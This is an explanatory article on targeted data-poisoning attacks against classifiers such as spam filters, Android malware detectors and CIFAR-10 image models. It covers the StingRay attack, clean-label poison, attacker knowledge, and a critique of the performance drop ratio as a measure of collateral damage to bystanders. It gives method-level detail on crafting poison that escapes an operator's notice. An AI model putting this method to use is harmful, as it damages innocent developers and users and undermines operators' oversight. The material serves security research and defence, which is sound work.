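# Targeted poisoning attacks on classifiers: the attacker's two goals, the people affected, and the measurement of collateral damage

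## How a targeted poisoning attack is set up: three parties and two goals

In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning classifier's training data so that the trained classifier gives one chosen input a chosen wrong label. The attacker also wants the classifier to keep working normally on every other input. Researchers described attacks of this kind on spam filters in 2008 and have since built them against malware detectors, image classifiers and systems that predict data breaches. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) introduced the framing with three parties and two goals, along with an attack named StingRay.

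### A detector and its training data

A classifier is a function h that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. For example, a company might sell a detector that labels phone apps "malicious" or "benign". The detector represents each app by a list of features, such as the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. Each app is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier divides this space into a malicious region and a benign region, and the border between them is called the decision boundary.

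To set this boundary, the company collects a training set of apps with known labels and runs a learning algorithm, which places the boundary so that the training apps fall, as far as possible, on the correct side. Suciu and colleagues call the source of the labels the oracle. It may be a human annotator for photographs or, for malware, VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files past many antivirus engines and shares the verdicts. The company then tries the classifier on a test set of apps that were not used in training. If the score is good enough, the company assumes that the classifier will also work on new apps and deploys it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe this routine as the normal one in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*.

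Suppose a small developer publishes a harmless app for hikers, and a rival with a similar product wants the detector to block it. The rival cannot edit the app, but it can submit files to the public sources where the detector's maker gathers training examples.

### Poisoning and its neighbours

Evasion, the better-known way to fool a classifier, happens after training. The attacker edits an input until it crosses the fixed decision boundary. A malware author might remove a suspicious permission, for instance. This requires control over the input. Poisoning instead moves the boundary during training and leaves the target unchanged. Suciu and colleagues therefore illustrate the limits of evasion with a competitor's harmless app, which the attacker cannot edit.

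NIST (2025), the US standards agency, groups poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants to break in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, degrades the classifier on all inputs until it is useless. Backdoor poisoning trains the classifier to give the attacker's label to any input that carries a trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph. Targeted poisoning changes the classifier's output on one input or a handful, with no trigger. The hiking app's rival can't use a backdoor, because the attacker has to put the trigger into the input before it is classified, and the rival can't alter someone else's app.

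*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes both an indiscriminate and a targeted poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from a user's past mail. The indiscriminate "dictionary attack" sent emails that contained an entire English dictionary. The filter learned these emails as spam, so it began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000 were enough to make it useless to most users. The targeted "focused attack" involves three parties, as in the hiking app example. A contractor who wants to keep a client from seeing a competitor's bid sends the client spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and employees.

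The arithmetic is simple enough to follow. Let s be the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain a given word, and g the share of the legitimate emails that contain it. SpamBayes gives the word a raw spam score of

s / (s + g).

Suppose there are 2,500 spam emails and 2,500 legitimate ones, and the competitor's name appears in 20 of the legitimate emails and none of the spam. The name scores 0. After the contractor has sent 300 spam emails containing the name, s is 300/2,800, or about 0.107, while g is still 20/2,500, or 0.008, so the name scores about 0.93. The filter smooths these scores and combines those of the most informative words, so one name may not be enough to get an email marked as spam, but a dozen familiar words probably will be. Nelson and colleagues tested such an attack on 20 legitimate emails picked at random. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in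 the target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, without altering the target emails.

The older literature uses "integrity" and "availability" differently from NIST. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) use "integrity" for attacks that let harmful input through and "availability" for attacks that block harmless input, however many inputs the attacker targets. In that scheme, the rival who wants the hiking app blocked mounts a targeted availability attack. NIST reserves "availability" for damage to the system as a whole and classifies every targeted poisoning attack, including the rival's, as an integrity attack.

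### Alice, Bob and Mallory

Suciu and colleagues name the parties after stock characters in cryptography. Alice is the victim, meaning both the classifier under attack and whoever trains and runs it. Mallory is the attacker. Bob is "the owner of the target instance", and they say little more about his role. When he takes no part in the attack or the training, "bystander" describes him well, though they don't use that term.

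Bob, the developer in the hiking example, has checked that the antivirus engines on VirusTotal do not flag his app, and he expects that Alice's detector will not flag it either. Without Mallory's attack he would be right, but after it the detector calls his app malicious, which is a false positive. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this direction of attack "defamation" and lists the software's developer, its vendor or its users as those it harms. Alice suffers too, since her product gives a wrong verdict and she will get the complaints, but the loss falls first on Bob, who neither built the detector nor chose its training data.

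Something close to this has happened to antivirus software. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a Reuters report from 2015, Microsoft's customers began to call in March 2013 because its antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's anti-malware research, took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had inserted malicious code into a legitimate file, and Microsoft had ruled the altered file malicious. The program then quarantined the original printer code because it looked so similar. His team later found thousands of other good files that had been altered this way. The antivirus maker Kaspersky said that an "unknown third party" had tricked it in November 2012 into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Two former employees accused Kaspersky of running such a campaign against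 its own rivals, which the company denied, and Reuters had no evidence linking it to the printer case. The report doesn't show that anyone poisoned a machine-learning model's training set, but it does describe harm to bystanders, since the trick played on Microsoft also affected a printer maker and its customers.

The attacker's other goal is a false negative. In this case Bob and Mallory are the same person, who has written a malicious app and wants Alice's detector to classify it as benign. The app has no innocent owner. Yang and colleagues, who call this evasion-oriented poisoning, note that it harms the people whose phones the detector protects and Alice as its operator. Mallory could also edit her own file, which would be ordinary evasion. In a targeted poisoning attack she changes the training data instead, so the malware keeps all its functions.

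Suciu and colleagues define the two directions symmetrically, but they think attackers will more often want the false negative, and their experiments on an Android malware detector cover only that case. The malware experiments therefore don't measure the blocking of a competitor's app, which is the example that motivates the paper. The directions also differ in who is likely to notice. Bob has every reason to find out that a detector blocks his app and to protest, as Microsoft's customers did, whereas only Mallory knows at first when malware gets through.

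### The two goals

The goals need a little notation. Write t for the target, y_t for its true label and y_d for the label that Mallory desires. Write S* for the training set as it would have been without her, and A for Alice's learning algorithm. Training on clean data yields the pristine classifier h* = A(S*), and this classifier gets the target right:

h*(t) = y_t.

Mallory turns S* into a poisoned training set S. Alice trains on it without knowing, and obtains the poisoned classifier h = A(S). Mallory's first goal is that

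h(t) = y_d, where y_d differs from y_t.

The definition needs the condition on h* because, if the pristine detector had already blocked the hiking app, a block after the attack would not show that the poison had any effect.

Her second goal is that h should perform about as well overall as h*. Suciu and colleagues call any loss in performance collateral damage and measure it with the performance drop ratio, the performance of h divided by that of h*, so a value of 1 means no measured loss. The damage tends to begin close to the target. When Mallory moves the boundary so that the hiking app is misclassified, other harmless apps with similar features may be misclassified too, and their developers also become bystanders. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state the second goal more strictly in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, asking that the attack leave "all other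 predictions intact". This is stricter because an average can stay the same while individual predictions change.

Xu and colleagues also write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, which shows why the attack is hard to compute. In the notation above, with P for the poison examples, w for the classifier's internal parameters and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answers get worse, the problem reads:

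choose P to minimise ℓ((t, y_d), w), where w minimises ℓ(S, w) and S contains P.

In the outer problem, Mallory tries to minimize the classifier's loss on t with the wrong label. The inner problem is Alice's ordinary training. Mallory can't set w directly. She can only choose P, which affects her objective only through the parameters that Alice's training produces. To solve the problem exactly, she would have to retrain the classifier for every candidate set of poison, so practical attacks use approximations. The formula has no term for the other inputs. The second goal is served indirectly, because most of S is still clean and Alice's training still has to fit it, as long as the poisoning budget (the share of training examples that Mallory may add or alter) stays small. A typical budget in this research is 1%.

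When a classifier has only two labels, such as "benign" and "malicious", any error on the target is the error Mallory wants. With more labels, the two goals differ. If a classifier sorts photographs into ten classes, a picture of a dog has nine wrong labels, and an attacker who wants "cat" fails if the answer is "frog". Every success on the specific label is also a misclassification, but not the reverse, so Xu and colleagues call their criterion "strictly stronger than misclassification". Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between error-specific and error-generic attacks in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning. In practice, an attacker often needs a specific label. For example, an attacker who wants a car to drive on past a stop sign might need it to be read as a speed limit, because a car that reads it as a give-way sign at least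 slows down. Success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if they count the same outcomes as success. SpamBayes, for example, has a third label, "unsure", and the 60% of target emails on which the filter changed its verdict include those that moved only to "unsure".

One reason Mallory cares about Alice's other decisions is that widespread errors would make Alice suspicious. NIST observes that indiscriminate poisoning is usually easy to spot because it lowers the standard performance figures that any operator watches. If the detector's accuracy collapses on the test set, Alice will not deploy it, or she will go through her training data and start again. The better the pristine classifier, the smaller the drop Mallory can cause unnoticed, because a drop is harder to mistake for noise in a system that rarely errs.

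The other reason is that collateral damage, as Suciu and colleagues point out, lowers confidence in the classifier's predictions and so weakens the attack. A verdict of "malicious" on the hiking app hurts Bob only as long as people act on the detector's verdicts, and people will soon switch off a detector that flags half the apps in the store. This argument is much stronger when the attacker wants a false positive than when she wants a false negative. A spammer gains when the user gives up on the filter, which Nelson and colleagues present as the aim of their dictionary attack. A malware author likewise loses nothing if Alice's customers uninstall the detector, but she has to fear that Alice will notice, clean the data and retrain. Barreno and colleagues describe the problem for users, who may abandon the system if they detect a failure and can face even greater risks if they don't.

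### What Mallory knows and what she can change

How dangerous a targeted poisoning attack is depends on the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. An attacker who knows everything about the system is usually called white-box, and one who knows little or nothing is called black-box. Suciu and colleagues found these terms too coarse. One paper's black-box attacker knew every feature the classifier used, while another's had only the raw files. A commercial malware detector may well combine a published architecture with private training data, and well-known features with secret ones. Suciu and colleagues therefore describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL.

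| Dimension | What it covers | In the case of the hiking app |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The features that Mallory can read | She may know that the detector looks at permissions, but not that it also uses a secret reputation score |
| Algorithm | The learning algorithm with which she prepares her poison | She may know the type of classifier but not its settings, or may have to guess both |
| Instances | The labelled examples available to her | She may have all of Alice's training apps, some of them, or only similar apps that she collected herself |
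| Leverage | The features that she can modify | She can add a permission to an app that she submits, but cannot set its reputation score |

The first three dimensions concern Mallory's knowledge, which matters because she tests her poison on a surrogate classifier that she trains as a stand-in for Alice's. If the surrogate lacks some features or uses a different algorithm, its boundary will differ from that of Alice's classifier, and poison that works on the surrogate may fail against Alice's. If Mallory has too few training examples, the surrogate will have gaps that Alice's classifier does not have. Her poison will exploit those gaps, and she will overestimate her chances of success. Leverage concerns Mallory's control over the features. It limits where in the feature space she can place her examples, and so how far they can push the boundary. Features she cannot change may even cancel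 the effect of those she can.

Suciu and colleagues always assume that Mallory can read the target's features. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà and colleagues treat knowledge of the inputs that the attacker wants misclassified as a separate matter, and find that some attacks do not work without it. The assumption is safe for a published app, because the rival can download a copy, but not for an email that nobody has sent yet, which is why the contractor had to guess at the words.

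Most experiments assume the attacker knows more than a real one would. Xu and colleagues assume full knowledge of the clean data, the model and the training procedure in order to measure the strongest threat, and they report that attacks prepared on surrogate models perform much worse. Success rates from such white-box experiments are best read as what a very well-informed attacker could achieve.

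### Why Mallory cannot simply lie about the label

If Mallory controls the labels, she can add the hiking app itself to the training set with the label "malicious". NIST notes that this works well, since the model learns the wrong label from a few mislabeled copies of the target. In many settings, however, somebody else assigns the labels. Mallory can submit Bob's app to VirusTotal as often as she likes, but the antivirus engines will find it harmless. If Alice collects that result, her detector gets another correctly labeled example of the app to train on.

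Research on targeted poisoning therefore concentrates on clean-label poisoning, in which the victim's normal labelling process, rather than the attacker, labels the poison examples. Mallory has to find examples that this process will label y_d and that also pull the boundary towards t. To have the hiking app blocked, she might add its permissions and web addresses to real malware. The engines correctly label the result malicious, and the detector learns to associate those features with malware. To get malware through, she does the reverse and adds some of its features to harmless apps. The doctored printer file of 2013 followed the first pattern, in which the altered file was correctly labelled malicious and the harmless original was then flagged because it resembled the altered one.

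"Clean" describes who assigns the label. In image research it usually also means that the label is true, because the attacker's changes are too small for a person to see and a picture of a cat still shows a cat. Antivirus labels are less certain to be true. Boris Sharov, the head of the Russian antivirus firm Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about an experiment in which his company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway. A week later half of the products did, which Sharov attributed to firms copying one another's verdicts. An antivirus company is also part of the oracle, so it can influence labels in a way that an ordinary attacker cannot. In an experiment that Kaspersky made public in 2010, it told VirusTotal that ten harmless files it had created were malicious, and as many as 14 other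 companies did the same within a week and a half, according to iTnews.

Without it, Mallory faces a trade-off. A poison example that resembles the target more closely shifts the decision boundary more, but the oracle is also more likely to give it the target's true label, and a filter for unusual data is more likely to remove it. The StingRay attack by Suciu and colleagues addresses this by starting from examples that already have the desired label and copying only a few of the target's features into each. Each example then shifts the boundary only slightly, so the attacker needs more of them, which uses more of the poisoning budget.

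## The performance drop ratio: what it measures and what it misses

Suciu and colleagues measure collateral damage with the performance drop ratio, or PDR, which compares the poisoned classifier h with the pristine classifier h*:

PDR = performance(h) / performance(h*).

Researchers who simulate an attack can train both a pristine and a poisoned classifier, score each on held-out test examples, and divide the poisoned classifier's score by the pristine one's. If the pristine detector classifies 99% of the test apps correctly and the poisoned one 97%, the performance drop ratio (PDR) is 97/99, or about 0.98. Despite the name, a larger PDR means a smaller drop, and the original paper is not consistent about this.

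The definition doesn't specify how to measure performance. Suciu and colleagues use accuracy (the share of inputs classified correctly) when the classes are about equally common, and the F1 score when one class is rare.

### Why accuracy fails for rare classes

Because malware is rare, the PDR of a malware detector depends heavily on the score used to compute it. The Drebin data set, used in the StingRay experiments with Android malware, contains 123,453 apps, of which only 5,560 (4.5%) are malicious. A detector that calls every app benign is right about the other 117,893, so its accuracy is 95.5%. If poisoning turned a detector with 99% accuracy into this useless one, the PDR computed from accuracy would be 0.955/0.99, or about 0.96, which would misleadingly suggest that the attack had done little damage.

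The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. Their harmonic mean works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of malicious apps that the detector flags, FP the number of harmless apps that it flags, and FN the number of malicious apps that it misses. The detector that calls everything benign flags nothing, so TP is 0, and both its F1 score and its PDR are 0 as well. This only works if "malicious" is the class being scored. With "benign" in that role, the same useless detector has a precision of 95.5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of almost 0.98.

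F1 is also more sensitive to small changes than accuracy. In a test set of 10,000 apps with the same mix as Drebin, 450 would be malicious. A pristine detector with 94% precision and recall, and so the same F1 score as the detector in the StingRay experiments, would flag 423 of the malicious apps, miss 27 and wrongly flag 27 harmless ones. If poisoning made it flag another 20 harmless apps, accuracy would fall from 99.46% to 99.26%, for a PDR of 0.998. The F1 score would fall from 0.94 to 0.92, for a PDR of 0.978.

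Even when the PDR is computed from F1, a value close to 1 can mean that many people are affected. In this example, a PDR of 0.99 corresponds to nine newly blocked apps among 9,550 harmless ones. At the same rate, in a store with a million harmless apps, the detector would block more than 900 of them because of an attack aimed at a single app.

### A fixed ratio and a good classifier

Suciu and colleagues use a ratio rather than a simple difference to reflect that Mallory must keep the drop smaller when the classifier rarely errs, but a given ratio actually allows a larger drop for such a classifier.

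Suppose that Mallory may not let the PDR fall below 0.99. If the pristine classifier has an accuracy of 99%, she can push it down to 98.01%, a drop of 0.99 percentage points. If its accuracy is only 60%, she can push it down to 59.4%, a drop of 0.6 points. In general, the permitted drop is

(1 − PDR) × accuracy of h*,

which grows with the accuracy of the pristine classifier. A fixed PDR therefore leaves Mallory more room in the better classifier.

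The contrast is sharper when we count errors. The good classifier's errors nearly double, from 100 to 199 in 10,000 decisions, while the poor one's rise by only 1.5%, from 4,000 to 4,060. Alice would probably notice the first change and miss the second. On a test set of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs, an accuracy of 99% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, and the good classifier's drop is about ten times that. At 60% accuracy the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the poor classifier's drop of 0.6 points is hard to distinguish from chance variation in the inputs drawn.

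A ratio of error rates would behave as intended. Write e* for the error rate of the pristine classifier and e for that of the poisoned one. If Mallory must keep e/e* at or below 1.1, she can take the good classifier from 1% errors to 1.1%, a drop of 0.1 points, and the poor one from 40% to 44%, a drop of 4 points. The two ratios are related by

e/e* = PDR + (1 − PDR)/e*,

when PDR is computed from accuracy. The last term explains the problem, since a small e* turns a small relative loss of accuracy into a large relative increase in errors. None of this calculation comes from the StingRay paper, but it needs nothing beyond the paper's definition. One could defend the PDR by saying that Alice should simply apply a stricter threshold to a better classifier. In that case, however, the threshold rather than the ratio would carry the information about suspicion.

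The difference is large at the thresholds that researchers use. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) count a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier loses less than 5% of its clean accuracy, which corresponds to a PDR above 0.95. They attribute the same threshold to Suciu and colleagues. Under that rule, a classifier with 99% accuracy could fall almost to 94.05%, making nearly six times as many errors, and the attack would still count as causing no significant damage.

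### A threshold that points both ways

In the StingRay algorithm, Mallory trains a classifier on the poisoned data, computes the PDR and compares it with a threshold before she releases her poison. The paper is inconsistent about which side of the threshold is acceptable. The list of constraints on the attack requires the PDR to be below the threshold, but in the pseudocode Mallory abandons the attack when the PDR is below the threshold.

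The pseudocode must be right, given the definition. Under the listed constraint, with a threshold of 0.95, Mallory would go ahead only if the classifier had lost more than 5% of its performance. The appendix to the technical report confirms this, since it describes an attack as successful if it changes the target's label without pushing the PDR below the threshold.

The slip makes sense if the list uses "PDR" for the size of the drop, which is 1 minus the ratio. Some of the paper's wording fits that reading too. Suciu and colleagues warn that an attack may become indiscriminate "if the PDR is large", and they describe a surrogate classifier as having a large PDR, though its PDR in the results is 0.90, one of the lower values. The numbers in the results follow the definition, so a reader can rely on them, but words such as "large" and "increased" may refer to the size of the drop.

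### Gains that cancel losses

The PDR measures only the net change in the score, so it can miss correct decisions that the classifier has lost. Let C be the number of test inputs that the pristine classifier gets right, L the number of these that the poisoned classifier gets wrong, and G the number that only the poisoned classifier gets right. Then, for accuracy,

PDR = (C − L + G)/C = 1 − L/C + G/C.

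If a classifier starts misclassifying 30 inputs and starts classifying 30 others correctly, the PDR is exactly 1. In the hiking app's store, that could mean that the detector starts blocking 30 harmless apps and stops blocking 30 other harmless ones. The gains don't help the 30 developers whose apps are now blocked. Retraining can easily produce such gains, because moving the boundary corrects some errors while introducing others.

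Researchers usually report the mean PDR over attacks on many targets, which removes more detail. A mean of 0.97 over 100 attacks could come from 100 attacks with a PDR of 0.97 each, or from 90 that did no measurable damage and ten that left the classifier with 70% of its performance. The difference matters to Mallory because, in the second case, one attack in ten would probably give her away.

How much these gaps matter depends on what the ratio is used for. A summary score is a sensible way to judge whether Alice will notice the attack, because she watches summary scores too. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) similarly notes that targeted attacks may not alert a model's owner because they have little effect on accuracy and recall. But the ratio is the wrong measure of how many bystanders the attack harmed,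 because it shows only the net change. Suciu and colleagues use the PDR for both purposes.

Stable accuracy doesn't guarantee secrecy either. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) studied backdoor attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker also wants to preserve accuracy. Their detection method compares a suspect model with a repaired copy and measures whether the suspect reacts more strongly to changes in the input, so it doesn't rely on a drop in accuracy. A defender who checks more than accuracy could therefore still detect an attack with a PDR of 1, although they tested this on backdoors rather than on attacks without a trigger.

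### When a value above 1 means nothing

A PDR can differ from 1 even if the poison had no effect on the other inputs. One reason is that training a neural network involves chance. In one StingRay experiment, Mallory knew everything about Alice's image classifier, so her own copy should have responded to the poison exactly as Alice's did. But the success rates differed, which Suciu and colleagues traced to their software. It did not always process the training images in the same order, so it produced slightly different networks. If, by chance, the pristine network reaches 77.8% accuracy and the poisoned one 78.2%, the PDR is 1.005, and the poison seems to have improved the classifier.

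Unequal training can have the same effect. In the StingRay image experiments, the victim updates an existing network with batches that mix poison and clean images. Further training may change a network's accuracy even without poison, so the proper baseline is a network that has received the same update with clean images only. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), a study of another targeted attack on image classifiers, uses this kind of baseline. It compares networks fine-tuned on the same data with and without the poison, and reports little drop in accuracy.

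The size of the test set also limits what a PDR can show. The image classifier attacked with StingRay had an accuracy of 78%, and Suciu and colleagues set aside 10,000 images for validation and testing. If all 10,000 serve to measure an accuracy p of 0.78, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.78 × 0.22/10,000) ≈ 0.0041,

or about 0.4 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is twice that, so the accuracy on new images of the same kind probably lies between 77.2% and 78.8%. If researchers tested h and h* on two separate samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a PDR anywhere between 0.985 and 1.015.

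Testing both classifiers on the same images removes much of this error, since a hard image tends to be hard for both. The remaining error depends on the images that only one of them gets right. With 30 losses and 30 gains, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √60/10,000, or less than 0.08 points. Two networks from separate training runs may disagree about far more images, with or without poison. With 500 losses and 500 gains, the standard error rises to about 0.3 points. Judging a PDR of 0.99 for this classifier, a drop of 0.78 points, would require knowing how much accuracy varies when the same clean training is repeated. The StingRay paper reports an average PDR of 0.97 for this classifier, a drop of 2.3 points, which is too large for sampling error to explain.

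F1 scores for rare classes are much noisier. StingRay also targets a classifier that uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities will be exploited. Of the 4,140 vulnerabilities in its data set, 268 have a known exploit. The test set is 40% of the data, so it has about 107 positive examples. The pristine classifier has an F1 score of 40%, which it would reach, for example, with 43 correct warnings, 64 false alarms and 64 misses. If a retrained classifier catches one more of the 107, the F1 score rises from 0.402 to 0.409 and the PDR is 1.018. If it catches one fewer, the PDR is 0.981. A single vulnerability shifts the ratio by almost 0.02, so a test set this small cannot support a PDR given to two decimal places.

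### Other ways to measure the damage

Researchers could report the same experiments in several other ways. The table applies five measures to four invented attacks. Each classifier's test set has 10,000 inputs, with 1,000 in each of ten classes, and the errors are spread evenly over the classes except in the last row.

| Change in accuracy | PDR | Drop in percentage points | Error ratio | Right decisions that became wrong | Largest loss in any class |
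|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98.01%, no gains | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 99 | About 1 point |
| 60% to 59.4%, no gains | 0.99 | 0.6 | 1.015 | 60 | 0.6 points |
| 78% to 78%, 30 losses and 30 gains | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 0 points |
| 78% to 76%, all losses in one class | 0.974 | 2 | 1.09 | 200 | 20 points |

The drop in percentage points is the simplest of these measures and a common choice in poisoning research. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) calls it the "clean accuracy drop". A drop of one point means a net increase of one wrong decision in every hundred, whatever the classifier's accuracy was before. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), which concerns indiscriminate attacks, reports mean drops of 0.014, 0.132 and 0.260 on three data sets when poison made up 5% of the training data.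 On a fourth data set, both the poisoned and clean models had low accuracy, so the paper does not attribute the low accuracy to the poison. Any measure of damage therefore needs to be reported with the pristine score. A PDR of 1 for the exploit predictor, for example, would only mean that its F1 score, already low at 40%, had not changed.

The error ratio is useful for judging whether Alice will notice, as the earlier example showed. It becomes unstable when the pristine classifier is nearly perfect. If h* makes three errors on the whole test set, three more errors double the ratio. If h* makes none, the ratio is undefined.

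Neither measure separates losses from gains, which requires comparing the two classifiers' decisions input by input. *StabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, takes the questions that a model answers correctly and computes the share that it gets wrong after a misleading addition to the conversation. Applied to poisoning, the same formula would give L/C from the equation above, which equals 1 − PDR if there are no gains and is larger otherwise.

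Ma and colleagues came close to such a count. Their visual tool for examining poisoned classifiers includes StingRay among its attacks and marks every "innocent" training example whose label flipped as a side effect. In one demonstration, they trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten sixes from eights, using 200 images of each. StingRay caused it to misclassify one particular eight as a six, with poison making up 3.5% of the training data. The performance scores barely changed, and no innocent example flipped. In the other demonstration, an attack on a spam filter flipped a number of innocent emails, all close to the decision boundary. The tool can therefore distinguish an attack that harms only its target from one that also harms the target's neighbours. However, it counts flips among training examples, and a count on held-out inputs would better reflect the effect on people whose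 emails or apps are classified later.

The drop in accuracy for each class shows where the damage fell. In the last row of the table, one class loses a fifth of its inputs while overall accuracy falls by only two points. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports both overall accuracy and accuracy on the attacked class for experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With one faint trigger pattern and 1,000 poison images, overall accuracy was 92% and accuracy on the attacked class was 91%. With 4,000 poison images, the figures were 90% and 88%, so the attacked class lost slightly more than the average. *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning via User Elimination* (2024) uses "source class recall", the share of the attacked class that the model still recognises. But the group harmed may not match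 any one class, and per-class figures can then show almost as little damage as the PDR.

For bystanders, the number of correct decisions that became wrong is the most informative of the five, ideally broken down by class. Counting them requires no additional training, because anyone who can compute a PDR already has both classifiers and can compare their predictions.

### Who can compute it

Outside a laboratory, almost nobody has both classifiers. Alice has the poisoned one, h, and to obtain h* she would have to retrain on clean data, but she doesn't know which of her examples are poison. Lukas and Kerschbaum assume that a defender has a small set of trusted images, enough to repair a model but too few to train an accurate one from scratch. Alice could use such a set to measure the performance of h fairly well, but she still wouldn't know how h* would have performed.

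Alice can compare h with last month's version instead, but this may mislead her. Suppose last month's detector had an accuracy of 98%, and this month's new data would have raised it to 98.6% without the attack. With the poison, it rises only to 98.2%. The true PDR is 98.2/98.6, or 0.996, but Alice divides by last month's score, gets 1.002, and sees a small improvement. Her test set may also be compromised. If she collects apps from public sources and splits them at random into training and test sets, some of Mallory's poison ends up among the test apps. A classifier trained on the rest of the poison will probably label those apps as the oracle did.

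Mallory's view is no better unless she knows everything about Alice's system. Suciu and colleagues distinguish the actual PDR, measured on the victim's classifier, from the perceived PDR, which the attacker measures on her surrogate. The two were close in all their experiments on the image classifier but sometimes differed widely for the malware detector. One surrogate gave a perceived PDR of 1.04 and another gave 0.67, while the actual value in both cases was 0.99. The attacker who measured 0.67 had only 851 training apps. Her successful attacks used about 50 poison examples on average, which is 6% of 851 but less than 0.1% of the roughly 85,000 apps in the victim's training set. This probably explains why the poison seemed far more destructive to her than it was. With a threshold of 0.95, she would have called off attacks that did hardly any measurable damage.

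Bob can't compute the ratio, and it would be of little use to him if he could. If the target is one of 10,000 test inputs, misclassifying it lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Bob therefore couldn't tell from a PDR of 1 whether an attack had succeeded or there had been no attack.

### How far later research adopted the ratio

Later work used the StingRay attack as a reference point but largely did not adopt its measure of damage. Ma and colleagues reimplemented the attack a year later and reported accuracy, recall, F1 and counts of each type of error instead. Hong and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the StingRay paper, switched to the "relative accuracy drop", the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, or 1 − PDR. A larger value then means more damage, as the name suggests, so a limit on it has to be an upper limit. *Fabricated Flips* (2022), on the poisoning of models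 that many users train together, uses almost the same formula but calls it the "attack success rate". The attacker there aims to lower overall accuracy, so a higher value means more success, whereas in a targeted attack it would count against her. None of these poisoning papers uses the name "performance drop ratio".

The name and abbreviation are nevertheless common in research on language models, where they mean something different. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced a "performance drop rate" (also PDR) for the relative loss in performance when someone tampers with a model's instructions. It is 1 minus the ratio of the score after tampering to the score before, so 0 means no loss and a negative value means an improvement. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) still uses this definition. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) criticises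 the measure for treating gains and losses unequally. A rise in score from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −700%, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 87.5%, so a few large gains can dominate an average. The PDR for poisoning has the same asymmetry in principle, with values of 8 and 0.125 for these two cases, but it matters less there because poisoned and pristine classifiers usually have similar scores.

PDR has since acquired a third meaning. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which tests AI agents that receive corrupted results from their software tools, uses it for "poison delivery rate", the share of runs in which the corruption occurred.

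*J&H* (2025), a test of language models on legal questions, is the most likely source of confusion because it uses the same name, "performance drop ratio", for 1 minus the StingRay ratio. One model in that test answered 67.1% of the questions correctly at first and 51.9% under an attack that supplied information about similar crimes. The paper reports a PDR of 22.65%, but the StingRay definition would give 0.77. A PDR of 0.05 means that a model lost 5% of its performance under the *J&H* definition and 95% under StingRay's.

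## An image classifier attacked with StingRay

In the 2018 paper that introduced the performance drop ratio, Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay on four classifiers. Three work with security data, such as the features of Android apps, and the fourth sorts small photographs into ten classes. StingRay succeeded most often against the image classifier, but it also did the most collateral damage there.

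### How StingRay builds its poison

Suppose Mallory wants the classifier to label a particular photograph of a dog as "cat". She trains a surrogate classifier on the images she has. Then she randomly picks an image already labeled "cat" that lies within a set distance of the target. She gets a clean label because the image shows a real cat. Since it is also close to the target, she has to change it less, so the result is less likely to look odd among the other training images.

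Next, Mallory alters the cat image slightly to make it more like the target. One such image has little effect, but she copies different features of the target into different cat images, and the classifier learns from them together to associate these features with the label "cat". This step serves her first goal, which is to make the classifier mislabel the target.

Before she keeps a poison image, Mallory estimates its individual effect by training small classifiers with and without it. If the effect is too large, she discards the image. This mainly protects her against defences that test training examples one at a time and remove the harmful ones. The paper describes the effect both as a change in the classifier's loss and as a change in its prediction on the target. If Mallory measures the loss over many images, discarding the images with large effects also limits the damage to other inputs.

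After each addition she retrains the surrogate and checks the target again. She stops when the surrogate classifies the dog as a cat and she has a required minimum of poison images, or when she exceeds her budget. The minimum gives her spare poison images in case Alice filters some out.

Mallory checks her second goal only after the loop ends. She releases the poison only if the target has flipped and the surrogate's PDR is not below her threshold. Because of this order, StingRay builds one set of poison images that works and rejects it if the damage is too great, rather than searching for the least damaging set.

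### The test on CIFAR-10

The victim in the image experiment was a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. It classified 78% of the validation images correctly. *Technical Report*, the longer version of the paper by Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), describes how they made poison for the network.

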